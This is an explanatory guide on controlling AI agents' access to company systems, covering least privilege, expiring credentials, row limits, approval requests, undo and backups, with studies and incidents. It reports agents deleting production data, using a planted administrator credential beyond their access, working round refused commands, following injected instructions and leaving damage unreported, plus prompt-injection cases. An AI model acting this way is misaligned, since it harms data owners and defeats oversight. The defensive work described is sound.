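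The main drawback of giving each agent its own account is the added administrative work. A bank with 134 agents has 134 more accounts to review, and an agent can't use a system that its user can open if nobody thought to grant the agent access.

### Least privilege

*Least privilege* means giving an account only the permissions its task requires. Most accounts have far more. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a test with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. A company therefore can't count on an agent to leave permissions it doesn't need unused.

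One example of an agent with more access than it needs is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where developers store code in projects called repositories. With an older type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools in every repository its user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. In one reported attack, an instruction hidden in a public repository made an agent read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this, but the assistant would need write access if the user next asked it to fix some code.

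A company can set permissions for a whole role or for each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, compared the two using 600 task descriptions from a fictional company with six departments. Each description came with a list of the permissions, out of 15, that the task needed. Noyan gave riskier permissions more weight and measured how much of the total each method removed:

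| Method | Weighted permissions removed | Test tasks missing a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits for each department | 27.9% | Not reported |
| Department limits, plus a small language model that predicts what each task needs | 84.4% | 21% |

The 84.4% includes permissions that the model removed by mistake. Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed, and the small model missed that target. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, left only 11% of tasks without a needed permission, but it granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. An attacker who can alter the task description can make either model grant more permissions than the task needs.

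Permissions can also be too broad within a single tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting the values an agent can pass to a tool and how much data the tool returns, as well as which tools the agent can see. For the agent that repairs rejected payments, permission to edit payments is too broad, and permission to change the account number on a rejected payment is much closer to its task.

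Some equipment in energy companies can't enforce these limits because it accepts commands without checking who sent them. The company then has to enforce the limits in a separate program between the agent and the equipment, and block every other network route to the equipment.

### Credentials that expire

The token the PocketOS agent found was long-lived, according to Abdelwahab. If it had expired once Crane finished using it to manage web domains, the agent could not have deleted anything with it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends issuing credentials that expire when a job is complete, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them.

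Credential expiry mainly helps against forgotten and stolen credentials. It does little against an agent that misuses a valid one, since a 15-minute token leaves enough time for a nine-second deletion. Expiry can also interrupt a long task and leave a change half finished. If the service that issues credentials fails, every agent that depends on it stops.

Parkinson and colleagues propose combining expiry with a budget. An agent would start with a small set of permissions and pay for more by the minute. They suggest a base price of 1 for read access, 3 for write access and 9 for administrative access. The price would rise as the agent approached a dangerous combination of three things: text from an untrusted source, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. The base price would be multiplied by 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the three that the agent would have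 after the request. The multiplier would be 1.5 for one of them and 3 for two, and the system would refuse any request that gave the agent all three.

Under this rule, an agent that had read both a stranger's email and a customer's file could not send a message or edit a record until it restarted with an empty memory. This would block many attacks, but it would also block useful work, such as answering a complaint using the customer's history. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the idea.

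### Separate accounts for production and staging

Replit used one database for both testing and production, so the separation it later introduced would probably have prevented the deletion. PocketOS already had separate environments, but a single token worked in both. Railway offered tokens limited to one environment of one project, according to Abdelwahab, but this token covered Crane's whole account. A company therefore needs separate accounts as well as separate systems.

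Confining an agent to staging makes some work slower. The agent can't investigate a fault that appears only in production, and someone else has to move its tested changes there. A second account that can only read production data lets the agent investigate such faults but exposes customer data to it.

### No other credentials within reach

A staging account offers little protection if a file in staging contains a production password. Staff may also misjudge what a credential permits, as Crane did, so it is safer to keep all credentials, even those that seem harmless, out of an agent's reach.

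A separate program can hold the agent's credentials. The agent asks the program for an action, and the program adds the password and sends the request, so the password never enters the model's input. Staff also have to search old scripts, settings files and database tables for copies of the password. Some older software reads its password from a file and may need rewriting, and developers can no longer rely on scripts that work without setup.

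### Limits on rows and commands

Permissions determine which records an agent can change, but usually not how many. A bank can separately limit how many rows one command changes, how many commands an agent sends per minute, and how many rows it changes in a day.

These limits need to be combined. An agent that can change 100 rows per command and send ten commands a minute can change 1,000 rows a minute, enough to damage all 60,000 records in the earlier complaints example within an hour. Adding a daily limit of 2,000 rows would cap the damage at 2,000 records until the next day.

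To enforce a row limit, a program can run each command inside a *transaction*, a group of changes that the database can cancel before they become permanent. The database reports how many rows the command changed, and the program cancels the changes if the number is too high. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (Zhang, 2026) recommends this approach of putting the check where the information is for agents' work with data generally. It does not work for every command. MySQL, for example, permanently removes a whole table as soon as the command runs, even inside a transaction, so the agent's account must not have permission to remove tables.

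A row limit would have stopped an agent from deleting 4,000 standing orders with one command. It would probably not have prevented any of the four incidents at software companies, because those agents did not delete records row by row. The PocketOS agent needed only one command, so a limit on commands per minute would not have stopped it either.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends them to expose attempts to gain more access. Neither suggests a specific limit. A bank could take the agent's activity on its busiest legitimate day and add a margin. Large legitimate jobs will sometimes exceed the limit, and a person will then have to raise it temporarily.

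### How Kaya and colleagues tested permissions

The most detailed test of these controls on databases is the November 2026 study by Kaya and colleagues. They built production and staging versions of a fictional shop's database, with customers, orders, payments and support notes, and marked every fiftieth production record as protected. They counted a trial as a permanent loss if a protected record was still missing or wrongly changed after they tried the database's own recovery methods.

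They compared four conditions:

| Condition | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Default | The database as supplied, usually with an administrator's account |
| Least privilege | An account, generally based on the supplier's advice, that could add, edit and usually delete records but generally not remove or empty whole tables |
| Denylist | The default account, with a filter that rejected commands matching a list of dangerous patterns |
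| Minimum backup | A backup made with the supplier's tools, plus a change log if the database had one |

The study had two parts. In layer A, a script rather than an AI applied 22 mistakes to four databases under every condition, including combinations of conditions. In layer B, six small language models worked as agents on nine databases, in 9,468 trials. The agents had either the default account or the least-privilege one, and nobody had prepared a backup for recovery.

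Kaya and colleagues develop LibreDB Studio, a database tool, and their team also sells a commercial product. The study tested neither, although the test agent included one read-only function from LibreDB Studio. They published their hypotheses before the main trials but added several of the most informative analyses after seeing the first results.

### Layer A: scripted mistakes

Under default settings, most of the mistakes caused permanent loss:

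| Database | Permanent loss by default, out of the mistakes that applied | Permanent loss with the minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | None |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | None |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | None |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | None |

The backups worked every time, but Kaya and colleagues tested them under easy conditions. They made each backup when the shop's data was new, and no customer changed anything between the backup and the mistake. A bank would also have to preserve legitimate transactions made after the backup. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the recovery, so staff who restore these databases should check the list of accounts as well as the data.

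Least privilege and the denylist stopped different mistakes. The table covers the three databases that have user accounts, so the same mistake can count up to three times. The table leaves out five cases that both controls prevented.

| Mistake | Cases | Prevented by least privilege | Prevented by the stronger denylist | Prevented by both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a table | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
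| Deleting many records | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Changing many records | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Removing a table with someone else's credential | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Cleaning up production instead of staging | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wording a command to avoid the filter | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The denylist's results probably overstate how well it would work in practice. The same people wrote the filter and the mistakes used to test it in the same week, and a pattern-matching filter can miss a command that is written differently. The filter blocked a command that used another person's credential only because the command also removed a table, which was on the list.

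Neither control stopped a clean-up meant for staging from deleting production records, because the account had permission to delete records in both environments. An account limited to staging should have prevented this, but Kaya and colleagues did not test one.

### Layer B: agents on nine databases

In layer B, the agent had up to 15 turns to run commands, list the database's contents and write a final report. Most tasks sounded ordinary but contained a hazard that the request did not mention. These included freeing up disk space, resetting a corrupted staging environment, and summarising support notes, one of which contained a hidden instruction. Four simpler tasks tested whether the agent could use the database at all.

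The main comparison used four models and 12 tasks, with three wordings of each task and three runs of each wording, for a total of 432 trials for each database in each condition. The table shows the share of trials with permanent loss. The last two columns count only losses of original records, not of a backup copy that the shop kept beside its production data.

| Database | Any loss, default | Any loss, least privilege | Original records, default | Original records, least privilege |
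|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| SQLite | 15.5% | No user accounts | About 6% | No user accounts |

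The 432 trials provide much less evidence for these percentages than 432 different tasks would, because all three runs of the same wording gave the same result 94% to 96% of the time, and the three wordings of a task produced similar behaviour. Small differences between databases may therefore be due to chance.

Agents working on Cassandra were no more careful, and lost protected records in 62 default trials. But Cassandra automatically saves a copy before it empties or removes a table, and Kaya and colleagues recovered the records in all 62. They tested recovery on both databases within seconds of the damage. ClickHouse keeps a removed table for eight minutes, so a company that noticed the loss after ten would do worse than in these tests. Kaya and colleagues added the recovery tests after seeing the first results.

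Staff might recover more from a MySQL server that still had its full change log. MySQL keeps this log by default, but Kaya and colleagues loaded the data with logging off and cleared the log before each trial.

Across the nine databases, 392 default trials ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of them the agent destroyed only the backup copy. In 154 of these, the user had listed the tables the application needed and told the agent to remove everything else. The list omitted the backup, so deleting it followed the user's instructions. In the other 61, the agent deleted the backup to free up disk space. Like PocketOS, the shop kept a backup where the agent could delete it along with the data.

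The four models all ran on one laptop and had between 4 billion and 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the largest models have. Larger models may make fewer of these mistakes, although SABER found frequent harm among much more capable ones. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. Under default settings, permanent loss ranged from 3.0% with the safest model to 16.8% with the least safe.

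In 612 trials, the user announced a freeze on changes and asked how many orders customers had cancelled, and no agent changed anything. This is a better result than the Replit incident might suggest, but the tasks differed. Counting orders gave the agents little reason to change the database, whereas Replit's agent was trying to fix what looked like a fault.

### Why refusing one command may not prevent the loss

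Least privilege reduced the total loss on PostgreSQL from 13.7% to 5.1%, mainly because the agents could no longer remove the backup copy. It did not reduce the loss of original records, which was 4.9% with or without it.

In PostgreSQL, the least-privilege account could not use `DROP TABLE`, which removes a table, or `TRUNCATE`, which empties one. It could use `DELETE`, which removes some or all of a table's rows, because ordinary applications often need to remove individual records.

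A refused command leaves the agent's task unfinished, so the agent may choose a different command that has the same effect. In the disk-space task, agents responded to a refused `DROP TABLE` or `TRUNCATE` by deleting rows from the same table in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

The hidden instruction for automated assistants to delete every cancelled order caused even more of the loss, and the least-privilege account had permission to carry it out. On PostgreSQL, it accounted for 11 of the 21 default trials that lost original records, and for about as many under least privilege. Agents that read the instruction on ClickHouse, MySQL, PostgreSQL or SQLite followed it in 35% to 48% of trials.

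Least privilege worked much better where it blocked the operation that had caused the loss. On Valkey, commands that empty a whole database caused most of the record losses, and blocking them cut the loss of original records from 11.1% to zero. The default figure of 11.1% was unusually high partly because Kaya and colleagues had put the production data in the database that every connection opens first. The models completed only 8% to 26% of the simple tasks on Valkey, Kafka and MongoDB, so the results on those systems may not apply to more competent agents.

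When staff remove a permission, they should therefore check whether the account can still produce the same effect another way. A bank could withhold `DELETE` as well and have the agent mark records as cancelled instead. But if the agent can edit every field, it can still blank a record, so the bank also needs to restrict which fields the agent can edit and how many rows it can change.

The narrower accounts reduced success only slightly on the simple tasks. The largest drop, from 78% to 69% on Cassandra, could be due to chance. However, most of the accounts could not change a table's structure, even when the user asked.

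### Found credentials and missing reports

Kaya and colleagues had also left an administrator's credential in the shop's data. In the main least-privilege trials, agents came across it 106 times and used it 24 times. In 18 of those 24 cases, the user had asked for a change that the agent's own account could not make, so the agent completed its task with access nobody had given it. The database could not prevent this because the credential was valid.

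This count was also added later. In the task that Kaya and colleagues had designed to test the behaviour, the agents never found the credential, so they never used it. In 127 of that task's 288 trials, they instead tried to log in under other account names, and the database refused every attempt. A company should therefore replace default passwords as well as remove stored ones.

The agents' reports were a poor guide to what needed restoring. At least 20% of the trials that caused damage (149 of 739) ended without a usable account of it. In 123 of these, the agent wrote no report, almost always because it had run out of turns. Staff should find the damage by comparing the database with an earlier copy.

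### New permissions for the payment-repair agent

The bank in the earlier example could apply all of this to its payment-repair agent, which shares a folder with the salary file. Suppose the agent normally corrects up to 120 payments a day, worth £400 each on average.

| What the agent can do now | What the bank allows instead | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Edit any payment in the queue | Change the account number on rejected payments only | Correct a wrong amount or date |
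| Delete payments | Mark a payment for staff to delete | Remove duplicates itself |
| Edit any file in the shared folder | Save reports in a folder of its own | Nothing that it needs |
| Change any number of payments | Change up to 200 a day | Finish the work on an unusually busy day |

The agent can no longer reach the salary file or empty the queue. But it can still enter 200 wrong account numbers in a day and send £80,000 to the wrong people. Permissions can't prevent this, because entering a wrong account number is the same kind of change as entering a right one. A lower daily limit would reduce the possible loss, but any limit under 120 would leave some payments unrepaired on ordinary busy days.

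## Deciding which actions need approval

The bank can catch a wrong account number before it takes effect only if a person or another program checks the payment-repair agent's changes. Nobody can check everything an agent does, so the bank has to choose which actions wait for approval. It makes sense to start by asking whether staff could undo the action.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five *Reversibility Classes* and suggest a rule for each:

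| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0: No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| R1: Restorable | The agent can put everything back exactly as it was | Act, then notify someone |
| R2: Compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3: Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
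| R4: Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

R3 also covers changes to access, passwords, the availability of a service and physical equipment. An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions:

1. A complete copy of the earlier state exists.
2. The agent already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone's help.
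3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

A log of old account numbers may meet only the first condition. The third condition is easy to forget. After an agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, the Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), advised keeping a person in the loop, particularly when an agent's actions may involve outside services or other users.

An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and an unfamiliar action counts as R4. The class can also depend on the exact command, since the same database tool can read one row or delete a table. Waghmare and Sufi warn that even a command beginning with `SELECT`, which normally only reads data, may call a function that changes something.

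The classes do not measure how much harm an action does. Freezing every account at a bank is reversible, for example, but still harms customers. A bank therefore also needs limits on how large an action can be, whatever its class.

### Six actions in a bank and an energy company

| Action | Class | Reason | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank:** correct the account number on a queued payment | R1 | The bank has the old number, the agent can re-enter it, and the payment has not left | R4 once the bank sends the payment |
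| **Bank:** charge a customer a £25 fee | R2 | A refund makes up for it, though both entries stay on the statement | R3 if the fee makes a direct debit fail and staff have to sort out the consequences |
| **Bank:** release an instant payment to another bank | R4 | The payment is final when it arrives | Arguably R3 if the payment network has a process for asking for money back |
| **Energy:** test a switching plan in a simulation | R0 | The grid is unaffected | R3 if the same tool can reach live equipment |
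| **Energy:** open a circuit breaker | R3 | It changes physical equipment and may cut off customers | R4 if it injures someone |
| **Energy:** email customers' meter readings to the wrong company | R4 | The recipient has the data | Nothing, because a backup cannot undo a disclosure |

A company can sometimes delay an action's effect instead of asking for approval, as with the queued payment. If the bank holds corrected payments until 4 pm, every correction stays in R1 until then. Staff can review the day's 120 corrections in one sitting and reverse the bad ones before any money moves.

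### What the classes achieved on recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. They put 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. They tested the approach by working out when different rules would have required approval in 2,158 recorded runs from two existing benchmarks. Of these runs, 949 contained a prompt injection and the other 1,209 had no attack. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model.

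The attack achieved its goal in 47 runs. In 29 of these, Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible.

| Rule | Attack actions that needed approval, out of 29 | Requests in the 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before anything that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with session tracking | 29 | 1,904 |

With session tracking, once an agent has read data, any later action that could send data out counts as R4 unless the destination is on an approved list. This explains the whole improvement from 18 to 29. All 11 extra cases involved fetching a web page, which the rule treats as a possible leak because an agent can put stolen data in the address it requests. When Waghmare and Sufi counted fetching web pages as ordinary reading, the result fell back to 18.

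The benefit for a bank is uncertain. Six of the 29 attacks came from banking tasks, and all three rules would have triggered an approval request in all six. The result also doesn't show whether a person would have stopped the attacks, because nobody decided whether to approve the requests.

The registry's ratings are a bigger weakness. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, and gave a rating to 148. Although Sufi co-wrote the study, only 75 of these ratings matched the registry's, and 67 were higher. Agreement was lowest for the 31 tools listed as R1, which an agent may use without asking first. Sufi confirmed only one of them. A company should therefore test that it can reverse an action in its own systems before it puts the action in R1.

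### The workload

The classes produced nine more requests than the simpler rule of asking before every write, bringing the average to about 1.57 per harmless run. At that rate, a bank whose agents complete 2,000 runs a day would have to answer about 3,150 requests daily. At a minute each, this would take 52 staff hours, or the work of about seven full-time employees.

Reserving approval for irreversible actions would greatly reduce this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify 998,481 tool calls and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. The harmless runs above averaged about seven tool calls each, so 2,000 runs would contain about 14,500 calls. If 0.8% were irreversible, staff would review 116 a day, which would take about two hours.

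A bank's share would probably be higher, because nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo, and few were in finance. The bank would still need to control R2 and R3 actions in some other way, for example by capping the refunds an agent can make without approval at £500 a day.

### Approval without scrutiny

Large numbers of approval requests take up reviewers' time and also make the system less safe, because people stop reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that requests approval hundreds of times can be less safe than one that does so five times, because a tired reviewer may approve a malicious action along with the routine ones.

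The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and did not tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

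Anthropic was promoting an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than a bank employee would. But it is hard to attribute such a large gap to these two factors alone, and testers caught only six of the 116 commands the check missed. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

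Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still approve some actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. For most types of action, the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than the others did. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones could be higher or lower.

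Some people stop answering requests and let actions be approved automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval request did not explain what the command would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

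### Requests that people can judge

Better information makes reviewers more accurate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer can only spot the problem by knowing how the agent made the file.

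Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests. Each volunteer saw one of four types of request. The last column is the median decision time multiplied by the bank's 3,150 requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 14 |
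| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 20 |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 34 |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 29 |

The estimate of a minute per request was therefore somewhat high, but the fastest decisions were also the worst. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The summary may also have helped, but with 20 people in each group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

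The summary must not come from the agent, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading one. Hossain and colleagues designed an independent program that records the agent's actual commands and tracks which data went into each file. In a separate test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer who relied on it alone would miss the rest.

A *preview* shows what a command will change before it takes effect. For a database, a program can run the command in a transaction, count the affected rows and then cancel the transaction, as it does to enforce a row limit. In the earlier example of duplicate standing orders, a preview would have shown the reviewer that the agent was about to delete 4,000 orders. A sample of ten might have shown that they belonged to different customers and so couldn't be duplicates. At DataTalks.Club, a preview would have listed the course database among the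 things Terraform was about to destroy.

The approval should apply only to the exact command in the preview. If the preview shows that the command would affect 4,000 rows, but it would affect 9,000 when it runs, the program should cancel it and ask again. Previews also seem to encourage scrutiny. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands and changes to production settings without careful checking.

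A bank can require two people to approve mass deletions. Amazon made a similar change after the Kiro incident. But adding a second approver helps less than showing one approver a full summary. If a person who sees only a short description approves 55% of harmful requests, two such people deciding independently would both approve about 30%. One person with the full summary approves 24%, and two would both approve about 6%. The real figures for two people would be higher, since colleagues tend to miss the same things and each may assume that the other has checked.

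Two approvers also double the work, so the bank might require them only once an agent's deletions pass 100 records in a day.

### Transactions and compensating actions

Some mistakes will get past any reviewer, so the bank also needs ways to reverse them. The cleanest way is to make changes inside a transaction, but the database can cancel a transaction only until it *commits*, which makes the changes permanent. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that committed each change before reporting back to the agent, so when they tried to cancel the change, no transaction was still open.

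A bank usually can't keep a transaction open while someone decides, because the database may lock the affected records and hold up customers' payments. It is better to cancel the transaction after the preview and rerun the command once someone approves it. Canceling a transaction in one database also can't undo what another company's system has done.

For tasks that cross several systems, engineers use the *saga pattern*, which dates from 1987. They split the task into steps and give each one a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets an earlier one which nobody can erase. If a step fails, a program runs the compensating actions in reverse order. Suppose an agent sets up a loan:

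| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| 1. Reserve £10,000 | Release the reservation |
| 2. Open a loan account | Close the account |
| 3. Charge a £100 fee | Refund £100 |
| 4. Send £10,000 to the customer's other bank | None that the lender controls |

If step 4 fails, the program refunds the fee, closes the account and releases the money, but the customer's statement still shows a fee and a refund. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue that compensation always has some such drawback, even with a better model. They suggest putting irreversible steps as late as possible. Here, sending the money comes last, so a failure in any earlier step is fairly easy to fix.

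Compensation is harder if the agent does not know whether a step succeeded. The other bank may receive the £10,000, but its confirmation may get lost. If the agent assumes the payment failed and tries again, it pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this problem with two small language models. The agents completed 83.5% of trials when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. Simply trying again duplicated an action in 53% of trials.

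To prevent a retried request from being processed twice, the agent's program attaches a unique number, called an *idempotency key*, to each request, and the receiving system ignores any request with a number it has already processed. This raised the success rate for wire transfers from 65% to 100%. It works only if the receiving system checks the key, and several systems in the test did not. Before letting an agent retry payments, a bank should confirm that the payment system recognises repeated requests.

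### Automatic undo

STRATUS, a research system that repairs faults in cloud services, reverses its own failed repairs. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe how it handles each attempt:

1. It records the current state of the system.
2. A repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. A program scores the system's health from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and failed machines.
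4. If the score is no worse, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise an undo program reverses them, starting with the most recent, and the agent can try something else.

STRATUS also rejects or replaces commands that it cannot reverse. For example, if the agent tries to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup location instead.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 test problems (69.2%). It solved 23.1% when it could retry but not undo failed attempts, and 15.4% when it could not retry. Being able to undo failed attempts therefore made the agent more useful as well as safer, although 13 problems is a small sample and newer models might need fewer attempts. STRATUS averaged more than 13 minutes per problem, compared with just over a minute without retries. The evidence for such methods in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, comes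 mainly from test systems and code repositories, not from companies that use the methods in production.

The health score can miss errors that matter to a bank. If an agent posts the wrong interest on 4,000 accounts, no alerts fire and no machines break, so STRATUS would keep the change. The system also allows only one agent to make changes at a time, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't perfectly undo effects on outside systems.

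Before an agent takes an action, *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to undo it. The program builds a sequence of undo steps from descriptions the researchers wrote of how each tool's effects could be reversed, and it scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact reversal can score 1, while a step that only compensates for the effect scores lower the more is lost. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. For example, it would block a booking that the customer could cancel only with a 30% loss, because that would score at most 0.7.

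Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecoms tasks. Average performance improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four models did better on airline tasks, but the two strongest did worse, and five of the six did worse on retail tasks. The scores measure only task completion, so POLAR may have prevented harm that isn't reflected in them. But a bank that blocked every action without a good undo path would also block ordinary payments. A missing undo path is therefore a better reason to ask for approval than to block the action.

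Undo functions seem to be rare. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks, and calls rollback the rarest capability. It found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on governing or recovering it. A company that buys an agent should therefore assume the agent has no undo function until the supplier demonstrates one.

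### Where undo fails

Staff should approve an agent's action beforehand if its effects may be impossible to reverse. If such actions happen too fast for a person to review, an ordinary program should limit their size. Once a payment settles at another bank, the sender can ask for the money back, but the recipient may already have spent it. Disclosing data is even harder to reverse, because even a cooperative recipient cannot prove that no copy remains. In an energy company, closing a circuit breaker restores the power supply, but medicines that spoiled in a pharmacy's fridge during the outage are still lost.

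Undo can also destroy legitimate work. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, made a later edit on behalf of a colleague, and then tried three ways to reverse the agent's change:

| Method | Colleague edited a different paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole earlier file | Erased the colleague's work | Erased the colleague's work |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Left the file for a person to sort out | Left the file for a person to sort out |
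| Remove only the agent's edit | Kept the colleague's work | Left the file for a person to sort out |

The same thing happened in a database. The agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also removed that row. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a check that compared only those two states would have shown a perfect recovery despite the lost row.

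An undo program can avoid this by checking that each value is still the one the agent wrote. Suppose an agent wrongly changes a customer's phone number from one ending in 11 to one ending in 22. If the number still ends in 22, the program can restore the old one. If it now ends in 33, the customer has probably corrected it, and restoring the old number would send the next login code to the wrong phone. The program should leave that record alone and refer it to staff.

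## Keeping copies the agent cannot delete

An undo program can restore an old value only if a copy of it survives. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club had to rely on their cloud providers for copies. A company can make its own copies in advance, but it has to know which failures each kind of copy survives.

### What each kind of copy survives

A *replica* is a second live database that repeats every change made to the first, usually within seconds. A replica keeps a bank running when a machine or data centre fails, but if an agent deletes 4,000 standing orders, the replica deletes them too. The *Joint Statement on Heightened Cybersecurity Risk* (2020), from the US bank regulators FDIC and OCC, warns that near-instant copying can spread malware or processing errors to the backup data, "potentially making the damage irreversible".

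A snapshot is quick to make and restore, but it is often tied to the disk it copies, as Railway's backups of the PocketOS database were, so deleting the disk can delete the snapshot too. A separate backup is kept in another storage system with its own login, so it can survive the loss of the disk.

A change log can restore a database only if there is a backup to start from, and a log on the same disk as the database is lost if that disk is deleted. Railway copies the log to a separate storage area for customers who turn on point-in-time recovery.

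An *immutable backup* is a copy that no account can alter or delete before a set date. Suppliers sometimes use the word more loosely. AWS calls most of its backups immutable because nobody can edit them, but only its locked vaults stop everyone, including the account's owner, from deleting a copy early. An *offline copy* is one that staff disconnect from the network when not using it, such as a tape in a safe.

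| Kind of copy | What it survives | What it does not survive |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | A broken machine or a fire at one site | A deletion or wrong entry, which it repeats |
| Snapshot on the same volume | A bad change inside the database | Deletion of the volume |
| Separate backup | Deletion of the database and its volume | An agent with a login that can delete backups |
| Change log, with a backup | A mistake made between two backups | Loss of the log or of the backup it starts from |
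| Immutable backup | Deletion attempts from any account | Loss of the encryption key, or errors already in the data |
| Offline copy | Any command sent while it is disconnected | Physical loss, or errors already in the data |

The common 3-2-1 rule of thumb is to keep three copies on two devices, with one copy at another site. The rule does not require any copy to be offline, as James L points out in *Offline backups in an online world*, a 2019 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). An agent with the right login could therefore delete all three.

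### The independence test

A copy is independent of an agent if no credential that the agent holds, or could obtain from a system it can change, can delete the copy. Staff can test this by extending the list of the agent's reach:

1. Start with the credentials already on that list.
2. For each system the agent can change, add every credential that the system stores or uses, and then the systems which those credentials open.
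3. Repeat the second step until the list stops growing.
4. Check whether anything on the list can delete the copy, shorten the time the bank keeps it, destroy its encryption key or close the account that holds it.

Suppose an agent maintains a bank's database server and has no login to the backup storage. Every night, a backup program on the same server logs in to that storage, saves a new copy and deletes any copy older than 14 days. The agent can delete the copies by reading the program's password and logging in with it, or by changing "14 days" to "0 days". Checking only the agent's own account would not reveal this risk.

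The bank can fix this by giving the backup program a login that can add copies but not change or remove them, which James L compares to write-once storage. The storage service then removes each copy on its expiry date. The vault can also pull data from the bank's systems, as in AWS's design for a bank vault. In that design, automatic rules grant the necessary access only temporarily, so the production server does not need a permanent login to the vault.

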